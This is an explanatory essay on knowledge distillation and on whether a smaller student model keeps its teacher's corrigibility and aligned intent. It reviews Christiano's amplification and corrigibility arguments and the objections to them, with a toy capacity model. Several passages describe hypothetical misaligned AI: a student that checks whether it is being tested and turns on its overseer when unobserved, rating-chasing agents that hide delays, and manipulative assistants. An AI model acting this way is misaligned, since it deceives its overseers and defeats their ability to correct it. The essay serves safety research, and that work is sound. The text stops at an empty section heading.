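# What a smaller model keeps and loses when it is trained to imitate a more capable one

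## Teachers, students and what it means for a property to survive

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mostly to save time and money, because a very large model may be too slow to serve millions of people, while a small student can answer each request cheaply. Most research on distillation measures how much of the teacher's accuracy the student keeps. But the teacher may also be cautious with dangerous requests, open about the limits of its knowledge, or corrigible, which means disposed to keep its overseers informed and able to correct or stop it. A student with less capacity than its teacher cannot copy everything, and a good accuracy score does not show which properties it lost.

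### Training on a teacher's outputs

A model that sorts photographs into classes computes one score per class, called a logit, for each photograph and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Ordinary training compares those probabilities with a hard label, which gives the correct class a probability of one and every other class zero. Distillation uses a soft label, the full list of probabilities that the teacher assigns. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, explained the advantage with a picture of a BMW. A good classifier gives it only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than its chance of being a carrot. The ratios among the wrong answers carry information about which classes resemble each other, which a hard label omits.

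The usual measure of the student's error is the KL divergence, which expresses in units called nats how far one probability distribution lies from another. For an input $x$, with teacher probabilities $p_T$ and student probabilities $p_S$ over classes $j$, the imitation loss over $n$ training inputs is

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_j p_T(j \mid x_i)\,\ln\frac{p_T(j \mid x_i)}{p_S(j \mid x_i)}$$

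The inner sum is the KL divergence for one input. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Some invented numbers for the BMW show how it behaves:

| | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot | Loss against the hard label "car" | KL divergence from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0 |
| Student A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.223 | 0.073 |
| Student B | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.105 | 0.176 |

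Student B matches the teacher and beats Student A when scored against the hard label, but does much worse than Student A against the soft label because it rates the carrot nine times likelier than the truck. Both students give "car" as their top answer, so a test that counts only top answers would show no difference between either of them and the teacher. The order of the two distributions also matters. The 0.073 for Student A weights each discrepancy by the teacher's probabilities, while weighting by the student's own probabilities gives 0.147.

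When a teacher is nearly certain of its answer, the small probabilities it gives to other answers hardly affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues mention a handwritten 2 to which the teacher gives a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. They divide all the logits by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 20, and counting only those three classes, the probabilities of 2, 3 and 7 become roughly 0.54, 0.27 and 0.19, which a student can learn from. The student trains at the same temperature and goes back to a temperature of 1 afterwards.

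On the standard set of 10,000 handwritten test digits, their large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when trained to match the large network's soft labels. They then removed every 3 from the student's training set. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's soft labels for other digits. A student can evidently learn something that never appears in its training inputs. When the researchers raised one number in the network, its built-in bias towards answering "3", the student got 98.6% of the threes right. They chose the size of that adjustment using the test set, so the 98.6% is optimistic, but this doesn't affect the earlier result of 877.

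The same procedure works for language models, where the "classes" are the possible next words or pieces of words. Often, though, the student sees only text that the teacher wrote, not its probabilities. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) places training on only the teacher's written reasoning at the hard-label end of the spectrum, and warns that analyses of soft-label distillation do not simply carry over to it.

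### Amplification

A teacher can be a person working with several copies of the current student, rather than a single model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes using such a teacher in a method called iterated amplification, which is meant to train AI systems on tasks that no person can demonstrate or judge alone, such as designing a city's transit system. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes amplifying a model M as having a human answer questions with access to M. M is then repeatedly trained to imitate its own amplified version.

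One round runs as follows.

1. The system draws a question, for example what the largest risks are in a hundred-page design document.
2. The person thinks of a useful subquestion, passes it to a copy of the student, reads the answer, and repeats this a fixed number of times.
3. The person combines the subanswers into a final answer.
4. The student trains to produce that final answer directly from the original question, in one go.
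5. The improved student replaces the old copies, and the next round starts with a stronger teacher.

To save labour, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to predict the person's subquestions and final answers, and use it in place of the person most of the time. Breaking questions into subquestions serves only to generate training data. The student never has to reproduce those steps and may reach its answers in a quite different way, so an overseer who could read the teacher's working step by step has no such record for the student.

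Christiano and colleagues tried the scheme on five algorithmic puzzles, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The student learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. The researchers point out that the experiment cannot show whether people can break up real problems in this way. It also tests only skill, because every puzzle has a correct answer.

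Distilling an amplified teacher is useful only if the student takes less work to run. If each question takes five subquestions, the teacher needs five calls to the model plus the person's time, and the student needs one call. If the student matched its teacher perfectly in every round, then after six rounds a single call would do the work of 5⁶, or 15,625, calls to the original model. A network with a fixed number of parameters and a fixed computing time per answer cannot keep doing this, so in some round it must fall short of its teacher on at least some questions. A student that uses less computation is not always worse, since a teacher can waste computation. In a speech-recognition test, Hinton and colleagues distilled ten models into one of the same size as each of them, and it kept more than 80% of the accuracy gained by averaging all ten. But when a teacher uses its extra computation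 well, a student that uses less loses something. What it loses depends partly on the mix of training questions, which according to Christiano and colleagues determines how the model allocates its capacity.

### Three reasons why a student differs from its teacher

A student may fail to match its teacher for several reasons. It may lack the capacity, in parameters, internal dimensions or computing time per answer, to represent what the teacher does. Its training data may be too scarce or unsuitable, so that many different students would match the teacher on the training inputs but differ on others. Or the training procedure may fail to find a good student even though one exists.

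Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, separate capacity from data with two theorems about a very simple case, in which teacher and student are both linear classifiers, that is, lists of weights that multiply the features of an input. Write $w_*$ for the teacher's weights and $w_0$ for the student's weights at the start. With unlimited training, a student of full capacity ends at

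$$\hat{w} = w_0 + P_X\,(w_* - w_0)$$

where $P_X$ keeps only the part of the gap that lies along directions covered by the training inputs. For a student confined to a smaller space of weights, the projection keeps only as much of those directions as falls inside that space.

Say a linear teacher has weights (3, 2, 1) and its student starts at (0, 0, 0). The training inputs vary only in the first two features, and the student can represent only the first and third, so it ends at (3, 0, 0). More varied data would let the student learn the third weight but not the second, which it cannot represent. Real networks are far from linear, and the theorems assume that training always reaches the best available solution, so they leave out the third cause of mismatch, which is training that falls short of it.

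That third cause is large. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, so that a perfect copy was possible. With a small image classifier, the student's top answer matched the teacher's on 78.95% of the training images after 300 passes through the training data, and on 83.3% after 5,000 passes. They then started the student partway along the line between random weights and the teacher's final weights. Starting a quarter of the way along made no difference, but starting 37.5% of the way along led to nearly 100% agreement, which shows that ordinary training had failed to find a copy the student could represent.

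In another experiment by Stanton and colleagues, the best way of varying the training images raised agreement on unseen images only slightly, from 84.5% with a plain method to 86%. As a control, they also tested students that had learned from a completely different teacher, and these often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did. Much of what looks like successful copying comes from two competent models giving the same right answers.

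The choice of loss can also hold a student back. *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that write text by filling in blanks over several passes. Two students were trained on the same teacher-written text. The one trained to minimise the KL divergence scored 122.37, and the one trained with the teacher's own objective scored 90.20, where lower is better, so the difference comes from the objective. By contrast, *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes a real shortage of capacity, in which longer training, other optimisers and modified losses all stop helping students below a certain size.

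Much published evidence does not tell these causes apart. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a larger teacher does not necessarily produce a better student, and attributes this to a "capacity gap". But the same result could also arise because the student needs more data or becomes harder to train. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap* notes that the term covers differences in reasoning style as well as in size. Dang and colleagues trained students of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on larger models' solutions to mathematics problems, and compared solutions that were already likely under the student model with ones that were unlikely. After five passes, the smallest student did better with the likely solutions on nine of ten tests and tied on the tenth, while the largest did better with the unlikely ones on nine of ten. They attribute this to capacity, but their students also come from different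 model families, and one is a specialist mathematics model, so size is not the only thing that varied. To tell whether a small student lost some property of its teacher because of its size, it helps to know whether a student of the teacher's own size, trained in the same way, would have lost it too.

### Competence and aligned intent

Competence is the ability to do a task well. A model has aligned intent if it tries to do what its overseer wants, whether or not it succeeds. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Paul Christiano defined an intent-aligned system as one that is "trying to do what we want it to do". Saying that a model is "trying" to do something means that this aim best predicts its choices across many situations.

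Suppose a travel assistant distilled from a stronger one has a user who needs to be in Lisbon for a nine o'clock meeting. The assistant looks for a flight that arrives in time, but it confuses the time zones and books one that lands at half past nine. When the user points this out, it rebooks and explains the mistake. Its intent is aligned but its competence is poor. Christiano and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which an agent learns to maximise the satisfaction its users report and becomes skilled at keeping up false appearances to earn high ratings. The agent is competent, but it pursues a goal that nobody wanted it to have. A project assistant of this kind might write fluent weekly reports that leave out every delay.

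Behaviour alone often doesn't show what an assistant is aiming for. While a project runs on time, an honest assistant and one that chases ratings write the same reports. An assistant that books a late flight may have confused time zones, or it may favour a particular airline. To tell such explanations apart, an observer needs cases where the two aims call for different actions, and a student capable enough that simple failure is an unlikely explanation, which small students often are not. Christiano and colleagues make a related point about people: a model of human preferences "is not identifiable", because nobody observes the preferences themselves. The same problem affects any test of Christiano's further claim that aligned intent survives distillation better than skill, since outputs don't directly show intent.

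### What a matching score leaves out

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, a position paper, treats distillation as a "lossy projection". Think of everything one could observe about a teacher on a given input as a long list: its answer, its confidence, the evidence it consulted, its behaviour near the limit of what it will do. Training and testing look at a few entries on the list. A student that matches those entries may differ on all the others, because nothing in the procedure constrains them. The common inference that a student with the teacher's score has the teacher's abilities is, as Wang says, logically unwarranted. From existing studies Wang draws up nine kinds of loss that a headline score can miss:

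| Kind of loss | What the student may still show | What it may have lost |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive distribution | The same top answer | Probabilities of the alternatives, degree of uncertainty |
| Representation and relations | Similar outputs | Internal features, attention patterns |
| Capability boundary | Average accuracy | Robustness on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, reliability for subgroups |
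| Privacy and memorisation | Usefulness on the task | The teacher's pattern of what leaks from its training data |
| Calibration and abstention | Correct answers when a test forces an answer | Reliable confidence, knowing when not to answer |
| Process and stability | A correct final answer, a plausible explanation | Self-checking, recovery from its own errors |
| Grounding | Factual-looking text | Choice of evidence, accurate citation |
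| Safety boundary | The style of a refusal | The right line between refusing too much and too little |
| Long tail and diversity | Common patterns | Rare cases, minority classes |

Wang offers the table as a checklist and does not claim that every loss occurs in every student. One study that Wang cites, on distilled models of computer code, found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that accuracy tests had missed. A better score is also poor evidence that a student copies its teacher more closely. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) compared four pairs of image classifiers and found that agreement with the teacher was about the same across the pairs, although the gains in accuracy differed. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only weak correlations between how closely a student matches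 its teacher and how well it performs.

Wang concedes that some divergence is welcome, as when a student drops its teacher's overconfidence, and that a narrow, low-risk task may need little checking. Wang proposes a short "Distillation Loss Statement" in which developers say which properties matter for the intended use, how they tested them and which losses they accept. Wang measures the loss of a property as the average difference between teacher and student on the inputs where that property matters, so a property can be said to survive if that difference is small. The table has no row for aligned intent. The safety boundary comes closest, but a student can refuse the right requests for reasons unrelated to its teacher's.

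Three questions remain about any student too small to copy its teacher completely. Which of the teacher's properties does it keep? Does aligned intent survive better or worse than competence? And since imitation loss is an average, what can we infer from a low loss about the student's behavior on rare inputs, especially high-stakes ones where one wrong answer can do serious harm?

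## The argument that good intent is easier to copy than skill

Iterated amplification can tolerate a student that loses some of its teacher's skill in each round. The next amplification gives the overseer more copies of the student and more time, and together they can do better than the student alone. Lost intent is harder to repair, because if the student starts pursuing something the overseer does not want, the overseer will be consulting many copies that all pursue it. Christiano therefore needed distillation to preserve aligned intent more reliably than competence, and he gave several reasons to expect that it would. Some concern how much of a model's capacity good intent takes up. Others, which have drawn most of the criticism, concern whether training will find it.

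### The 2017 argument

When Christiano described the scheme in 2017, he called a system "benign" if it acts according to the preferences of the people it serves, which is close to having aligned intent. The argument has four steps.

1. The teacher is slow and benign, for instance a person who consults an assistant thousands of times in an hour.
2. Training turns the teacher's judgements into a reward and uses it to produce a fast student. The student's abilities are roughly the intersection of what the teacher can do and what training can instil.
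3. If the training is robust, the student stays benign on inputs unlike those it trained on, even where it is incompetent.
4. If amplification also preserves benign behaviour, the new and stronger teacher is benign too, and the next round can begin.

As an example of this intersection, suppose the teacher can write a clear letter and compare a contract with three hundred earlier ones, while the training method could instil letter writing and strong chess. The student learns to write letters. It does not learn to compare the contracts, because the training cannot instil that skill, or to play strong chess, because the teacher cannot distinguish good moves from bad ones.

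Step 3 requires much more of the student's intent than of its skill. If a strike closes the airport, a travel assistant that has only ever booked flights may propose an absurd bus route. Christiano's scheme can tolerate that error if the assistant is still trying to get the traveller there. But step 3 only states this good intent as a condition that training has to meet, and gives no reason to expect it of a real student. Christiano named robustness as the largest technical uncertainty in the scheme. He also warned that nobody had formalised the argument from round to round, and that a small probability of failure might grow exponentially over the rounds. He still put the chance that the basic strategy would eventually work at "perhaps as high as 50%".

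His reason for optimism about intent comes from an estimate of costs. Let $a$ be the fraction by which learning the reward and training robustly slow everything down, $b$ the number of calls to the overseer for each call to the student, and $c$ the price of an overseer call relative to a student call. The overhead of doing things safely is then roughly

$$a + b\,c$$

Christiano said he would be happy with a slowdown of 10%, one overseer call for every 10,000 student calls, and an overseer that uses a thousand times as much compute as the student, for a total overhead of 0.10 + 0.0001 × 1000, or 20%. He hoped that $a$ would shrink as systems improved, partly because the extra thing the student has to learn, such as deferring to human control, may not become harder in proportion to the task. An assistant that moves from booking trips to scheduling a hospital's operating theatres has to learn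 far more about scheduling, but the instruction "tell the person in charge what you are doing, and stop when she says so" is much the same in both jobs. Christiano called this plausible but far from certain. It could fail in the hospital, where an assistant may have to understand a good deal about surgery to know which changes the person in charge would want to hear about.

Christiano also did not expect imitation alone to preserve good intent. Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to the programme that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, agrees that imitation loses fine detail, which raises the worry that a student might be mostly aligned after one round and badly misaligned after a hundred. In the full scheme, imitation mainly gets the student started. The amplified teacher also rewards the student for good work, questions it closely about its reasons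 at random moments, and severely penalises any sign of subversion. Students trained by imitation alone, like those of Hinton and colleagues, have no such checks. Christiano's scheme could therefore still work even if those students lose their teacher's good intent. If they keep it, imitation has preserved intent better than he was counting on.

### How much larger the model has to be

In the discussion that followed Zhu's guide, Christiano separated three questions that people tend to conflate. The first is whether several systems can combine into a stronger one without introducing new incorrigible behaviour. The second is whether a model trained to be corrigible in one situation will also be corrigible in a new one, and he said that his scheme did not rely on this. The third is how much bigger a model must be to behave corrigibly on all inputs in addition to doing its task well.

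In symbols, let $N(T)$ be the size of the smallest model that does task $T$ to some standard, and $N_c(T)$ the size of the smallest one that meets the same standard and is also corrigible on every input. The extra cost is

$$r(T) = \frac{N_c(T) - N(T)}{N(T)}$$

and the hope from 2017 amounts to saying that $r$ falls as tasks get harder. This way of putting it has the merit of giving intent and skill a common unit. Nobody can say whether losing 5% of a teacher's honesty is worse than losing 5% of its algebra, but parameters can be counted for both.

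As an invented example, if deferring takes 50 million parameters whatever the task, it adds 5% to a model of a billion parameters and 0.05% to one of a hundred billion. If the number of parameters it needs grows in step with the task, it adds 5% to both. A fixed number helps developers of very large systems, but distillation usually produces small ones. A student limited to 200 million parameters would have to use a quarter of them for deferring, so even if Christiano's hope is right, it helps the smallest students least.

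Much of the argument depends on the words "on every input". Christiano guessed that the smallest network that correctly labels every slightly altered photograph is bigger than the smallest one that gets most of them right. He expected corrigibility to be easier to achieve on every input because it does not require an exact boundary. An image classifier has to label every picture correctly, including those that fall between a cat and a dog, whereas a corrigible system only has to stay well clear of actions that would stop its overseer from being able to correct it. An assistant that asks before deleting any file will delay some harmless deletions, but it needs no fine judgement about which files matter.

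This works best where a wide margin has little downside. One participant in the discussion objected that an AI system helping to prevent a nuclear war cannot treat avoiding catastrophe as a separate part of the job, because it affects all the system's reasoning. Christiano conceded that he had spoken carelessly and that the risk of catastrophe cannot in general be separated out. A narrower version of his claim, about actions aimed at escaping correction, survives the objection, but the claim is much less persuasive for harm caused by bad judgement about the world.

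*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that safety depends on how a system behaves on the inputs it actually meets that give it a chance to go rogue, rather than on every input. That is a smaller set and should need a smaller model. The essay concedes that it is still hard to ensure that good motives carry over to those inputs on the first attempt that matters.

### Corrigibility as a broad target

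A student with too little capacity will get some things slightly wrong. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, argued that slight errors do not matter much if the thing being copied is corrigibility. He used the word broadly, so that a corrigible system also helps its overseers clarify what they want and keep later systems corrigible. Such a system does not need an accurate model of human values, because a rough idea of people is enough to predict that they want a machine to stop when they press the off button and do not want it to lie to them. Christiano also thought that judging whether a plan misleads somebody is much easier than devising a clever deception, so a system able to deceive should easily be able to tell that its overseer would object.

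Christiano contrasted this with a system that shares its overseer's long-term values and defers only because deferring serves them. If its copy of those values is slightly wrong, it has a reason to resist correction, and the two become adversaries. A corrigible system with a slightly wrong idea of what its overseer wants still knows that the overseer would like that idea to improve. Christiano compared the usual view of alignment to walking along a balance beam, and his own to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble leads back to the path. He also called this a broad basin of attraction. Zhu infers that, in distillation, corrigibility is more likely to improve than to worsen from one student to the next.

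The claim has two parts, and only the first applies to every kind of distillation. A student with a slightly imprecise idea of what its overseer wants may still ask before acting, regardless of who trained it or how. The second part, that the student will improve, also requires someone to notice the imprecision and use the student's cooperation to correct it. In iterated amplification, the person and the assistants do this in each round. When a company distils a finished model once and ships the result, the teacher's wish for a better successor affects the student only if it shows in the training data.

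Christiano said the argument about easy predictions applies mostly to inputs like those in training. He added that learned corrigibility can fail on unusual inputs, as any other learned skill can, so it does not protect against such failures. He gave about even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people could state in advance.

### Can labelled data find the simple core?

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Christiano credits with bringing the idea of corrigibility into AI, partly agrees. In his reply to Zhu's guide, he wrote that corrigibility probably has a core that is simpler than the whole of human values, in the sense that a shorter program could specify it. But he doubts that training on examples labelled by people would find this core, because he thinks deference is an "anti-natural" shape for a mind.

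He illustrates this with the belief that 51 is a prime number (it is 3 × 17). He thinks it is fairly simple to describe a brilliant reasoner that believes this, acts on it even at a loss, and never reasons its way out. But trying to produce that reasoner by training on examples labelled as if 51 were prime would work against almost everything else it learned about arithmetic. He thinks deference is similar, since nearly any way of thinking well leads a system to act on its own conclusions. A person might agree to defer to an alien whose values they find monstrous, but they would probably stop if they became vastly more intelligent.

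His second objection was more practical. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters step by step to reduce its loss, produces a network that mostly fits the training data but has "weird squiggles", unusual inputs on which it behaves in ways nobody intended. He did not think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them.

Christiano answered that the system would train on the odd inputs it produces, which would remove many of the squiggles. He accepted that this does not help with a single failure bad enough to disable the means of correcting it. For that case he relied on the wide margin, since a great many models satisfy an easy property and training only has to land on one of them. In *Corrigibility* he had already answered a related worry of Yudkowsky's, that a system which seemed corrigible while weak might reconsider the principle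 once it became smart. He expected corrigibility to shape how the system reasons in the first place, rather than to be a principle it could reconsider. He thought there was more than a one in three chance that AI alignment is a problem whose solution keeps working as systems grow, and he read Yudkowsky as more than 90% sure that it is not.

If Yudkowsky is right about the simple core, that lends some support to Christiano's view on size, although a short program does not always make for a small network. They would then disagree about whether training finds that core. The objection based on the example of 51 concerns minds that reflect on and rewrite their own thinking, which a small student copying a fixed teacher is unlikely to do. The objection about squiggles still applies to distillation, because squiggles can occur in a network of any size and being a copy does not protect a student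 from them.

Another difficulty is where the examples come from. Amplification breaks a question into small pieces, which protects the person answering from being misled by any one piece. Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, argued that this creates a dilemma. If the system learns from people in large chunks, a manipulative input may corrupt the person, and the system learns the corrupted version. If it learns in small chunks, it misses much of what people understand about being helpful and keeping somebody in control. Dai uses "corrigibility" in a slightly different sense from Christiano, and the point applies mainly to schemes in which the teacher is made of many small steps. The problem is serious for those schemes, because the student cannot copy an understanding that its teacher lost when the questions were broken up.

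### Aligned, or only weak?

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Armstrong (2018) had little objection to distillation itself, and wrote that whether it works is more an empirical question than a theoretical one. He objected to the phrase "preserve alignment", because almost every system is aligned only at certain tasks and with certain powers. A spam filter is aligned with its users as long as it has no influence over who sends what, and a system that only answers questions is aligned as long as it stays contained.

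Armstrong accepts that some process could probably guarantee that if one system is aligned on its tasks with the options it has, the next system will be aligned on the same tasks with the same options. Iterated amplification needs the next system to be aligned on bigger tasks with more options, which is a different and harder problem. A weak system may behave well only because it lacks the power to do otherwise or has not thought of the alternatives.

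Christiano's answer, as Armstrong later reported it, was to define an aligned system as one that takes no unaligned actions and also judges its successor in a way that preserves alignment, including the successor's ability to judge the next one. Armstrong agreed that alignment in this sense carries over from step to step, but found it far less intuitive that anyone could establish it for the first system. A commenter calculated that even if each step preserves alignment with a probability of 99.9%, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 90% of the time and a chain of 1,000 steps about 37%. Smaller steps make it easier for a system to judge its successor, but they also make the chain longer.

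Most of Armstrong's warning does not apply to ordinary distillation. A student that does its teacher's old job with less ability has the same tasks and no more options, which is the case he was willing to grant. But his warning still matters when people test small students. A small student may never deceive anyone because it cannot keep a false story consistent. Its record would look as if good intent had survived distillation, but a larger student trained in the same way might deceive people.

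In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Armstrong imagined a valet whose ageing employer asks for the family photograph albums before deciding which grandnephews will inherit. The employer cannot look at everything, so the valet's choice of what to put on top may decide who inherits. Even a representative selection may not be right, because it leaves open what the employer really values and whether the valet should coax him into admitting it. A list of forbidden methods does not help if a system can talk anybody into anything in an hour of pleasant conversation. Armstrong concluded that a strong form of corrigibility requires a system to work out what people truly value, which makes it about as hard to achieve as learning human values in full.

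Christiano agreed that nobody had pinned down corrigibility or had a training method that would ensure it. He proposed a test in which the overseer asks the system what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If it admits to steering the overseer towards some belief, the overseer tells it not to. If it lies, the overseer asks related questions, and it has to tell increasingly elaborate lies to stay consistent. Christiano concluded that the system must be either behaving corrigibly or working hard to deceive. Armstrong replied that a manipulative valet could truthfully say he was doing his best to help his employer write a will. Dai raised the case of an honest system with a biased grasp of moral philosophy. The user could question it at length, find nothing wrong, and still be persuaded of something false. Christiano accepted that this could happen but regarded it as a separate problem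 of lower priority.

That reply keeps corrigibility simple by leaving out the difficult things. Christiano's version may well be simple enough for a small student model to learn, but it would allow some of the manipulation that worried Armstrong. Later writers have not settled what corrigibility includes either. Max Harms, who wants it to be the only goal of a powerful system, listed its many properties, and *Simplifying Corrigibility* responded by reducing the idea to a bare minimum. Any estimate of its size in a network will depend on which version the researchers test. Dai gave the reason for aiming at corrigibility, which is that it seems to tolerate larger errors in learning than values do, but added that this "may well be a mirage".

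### A student that behaves well with a small exception

Another participant in the discussion of Zhu's guide described a student that spends 99% of its computation doing exactly what a corrigible system would do and the other 1% trying to work out whether anyone is testing it. When it is sure that nobody is, it will turn against its overseer. The participant suspected that there is a broad basin around seeming corrigible but not around being corrigible. There are so many ways to hide a small computation that overseers might need to understand the model's insides completely to find it.

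Christiano did not deny that such a student could exist, but he thought partial methods could reveal it without a complete understanding, such as a deliberate search for inputs that bring out the bad behaviour. He also argued that because gradient descent favours whatever improves results on the training inputs, a hidden plan can persist only if it shares machinery with something useful, so investigators can look for it there. He said that a system waiting to turn is already outside the basin. The basin rules out a gradual slide in which each copy is a little less corrigible than the last, but a distinct event could still push a system out, and training has to prevent that event by other means.

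When asked whether training would favour a student that uses all its computation for the task, Christiano said that this advantage did not by itself make bad behaviour unlikely. A saving of 1% is also small compared with the other inefficiencies of a trained network. He did not claim that a small student would be safer because it has no capacity to spare for plotting.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* makes the same argument without assuming that models plot. It compares AI developers to someone building a new kind of cargo ship who can test it only on a lake. Leaks and drag show up at once and are easy to fix, but the ship must later survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Fixing every fault found on the lake does not prepare it for that, so the builder needs a theory of how the ocean differs. In machine learning, the easiest fix for bad behaviour is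 to add training examples against it, which removes the behaviour but may leave its cause in place. The author accepts that better tools improve the odds slightly, but expects the gains to end once the visible faults are gone. The essay also quotes Christiano's later view that it is usually better to work on getting models to report honestly what they know, because the core difficulties are probably much the same and the goal is clearer.

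### Size, learnability and evidence

The argument contains several premises that can fail separately.

| Premise | What it concerns | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring adds little to the size that a task requires | Size | At equal skill, students that also pass demanding tests of deference have to be much larger, and the gap widens on harder tasks |
| Training finds a student that has both | Learnability | Students as large as the teacher keep its skill and lose its deference |
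| The student stays benign on unfamiliar inputs | Learnability | On unfamiliar inputs, students skilfully pursue something their overseer does not want |
| Small errors shrink from round to round | Learnability, and the overseer's vigilance | Deference declines over several rounds although each teacher approved its student |

The premise about size is the hardest to refute. A student that does the task and defers shows that its size is sufficient, but one that fails to defer is only weak evidence that its size is insufficient, because a better-trained student of the same size might have managed it. Stanton and colleagues started a student partway towards its teacher's weights, which suggests a way to test the premise. Researchers could start from a model that already defers, train it further on the task, and see whether it can reach full skill without losing its deference. If it can, a model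 of that size has room for both, and any ordinary student of that size that ends up without deference lost it in training. Even then, testing could not confirm that a student meets the standard "on every input", though a single bad input would show that it does not.

The kind of failure matters more than the number of failures when testing the premise about unfamiliar inputs. A student that books a ridiculous bus route has lost skill, as Christiano expected, but one that books an expensive car from a favoured company and hides the price has kept its skill and lost its good intent. Frequent failures of the second kind in students of well-behaved teachers would be strong evidence against his argument.

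Reasoning without experiments shows that a simple core can be hard to find and that good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave, but it cannot determine the value of $r$. "Defer to your overseer" is a short phrase in English, but how much a network must learn to follow it depends on what the network already represents. If a student's task has already required it to learn what an overseer is and what counts as a correction, it may need to learn only a little more to act on that knowledge. A student that has never needed those concepts has to learn them as well. Researchers can look inside models to find out how compactly they store such dispositions.

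A student may not learn to copy its teacher's good intent even if doing so would take few parameters. Training uses the student's limited capacity for whatever most reduces the imitation loss, and on most inputs a corrigible teacher and an incorrigible one give the same answer. If the teacher's deference changes its output on only one training input in a million, copying that deference perfectly will barely lower the average loss.

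## Theory of how a small model divides its capacity

A simple model shows how a student that cannot copy everything divides its capacity, and what this means for behaviour that rarely matters. Suppose the teacher has a list of separate skills. Skill $i$ matters on a fraction $f_i$ of the training inputs, a student without it pays a loss of $c_i$ on each of those inputs, and the whole skill takes up $s_i$ units of capacity. If the student holds a share $z_i$ of each skill, between 0 and 1, and has $S$ units of capacity in all, its imitation loss is

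$$L = \sum_i f_i\,c_i\,(1 - z_i) \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_i s_i\,z_i \le S$$

The product $f_i c_i$ is the skill's loss weight. Moving a small amount $\varepsilon$ of capacity from skill $a$ to skill $b$ removes $\varepsilon/s_a$ of skill $a$, which raises the loss by $\varepsilon f_a c_a/s_a$, and adds $\varepsilon/s_b$ of skill $b$, which lowers the loss by $\varepsilon f_b c_b/s_b$. The move lowers the total loss whenever $b$ has the larger loss weight per unit of capacity, $f_i c_i/s_i$. When no such move remains, the student has the skills with the highest $f_i c_i/s_i$ in full and lacks the rest, except that it may have part of one skill at the cut-off.

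In distillation, the cost $c_i$ measures disagreement with the teacher, not harm. If the teacher declines a dangerous request with probability 0.99 and a student without that behaviour declines it with probability 0.01, the KL divergence between them is 4.5 nats. The divergence is the same if the teacher recommends Lisbon over Porto with probability 0.99 and the student does so with probability 0.01. The sum accounts for the harm a wrong answer might do only if developers include it.

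### A student with room for 200 skills out of 1,000

Suppose that each input requires exactly one of 1,000 skills, and that all the skills take up the same capacity and add the same loss when missing. Suppose also that a skill's frequency is proportional to 1/rank, as is roughly true of words in natural language. The sum of 1/rank from 1 to 1,000 is 7.485, so the skill at rank $k$ is needed on a fraction $1/(7.485k)$ of inputs. The most common skill is needed on 13.4% of inputs, and the 200th on 0.067%, or about 1 in 1,500. A student with room for 200 skills keeps the 200 most common, which together cover 78.5% of inputs. If a student with no skills has a loss of 1, this one has a loss of 0.215.

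Suppose we add a safety behaviour that matters on one input in a million, takes up as much capacity as each of the other skills, and adds as much loss on the inputs where it is needed but missing. Its loss weight is about 670 times smaller than that of the 200th skill, so the student drops it. This raises the average loss by 0.000001, which no developer watching the average would notice. The student could still keep the behaviour in several ways.

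| How the student could produce the safe behaviour | Loss weight per unit of capacity | Above the cut-off of 0.00067? |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism of its own, with no extra weight | 0.000001 | No |
| A mechanism of its own, weighted slightly more than 670 times | Just over 0.00067 | Yes, in place of the 200th skill |
| A general mechanism that is active on 1% of inputs | 0.01 | Yes, between ranks 13 and 14 |
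| The same general mechanism, plus a link of its own that takes a hundredth of a skill's capacity | 0.0001 for the link | The mechanism yes, the link no |

Suppose a travel assistant rarely gets a request to cancel every booking a company has made, and the teacher asks for confirmation first. A student that needed a special mechanism for this would drop it. But the teacher may be applying a general habit of asking before any irreversible step, which affects one request in a hundred. The habit is then useful often enough in ordinary requests to be worth its capacity, so the student keeps it without extra weight. The last row shows a less favourable case, in which the student has the habit but needs a small additional link to recognise that this request calls for it. Without extra weight, the student keeps the link only if it takes less than about 1/670 of a typical skill's capacity.

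Under this rule, the student allocates capacity to aligned intent in the same way as to competence. Intent would survive better than most skills if it ran on a few general mechanisms that the student uses all the time, and worse if it consisted of many separate reactions to rare situations. A large gap between teacher and student on dangerous inputs also helps intent survive, because it raises the loss $c_i$ from missing the safe behaviour. If missing an ordinary skill adds 0.5 nats of loss and missing the safe behaviour adds 4.5, the safe behaviour needs an extra weight of about 74, compared with about 670 if the losses were equal.

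### Storing more features than dimensions

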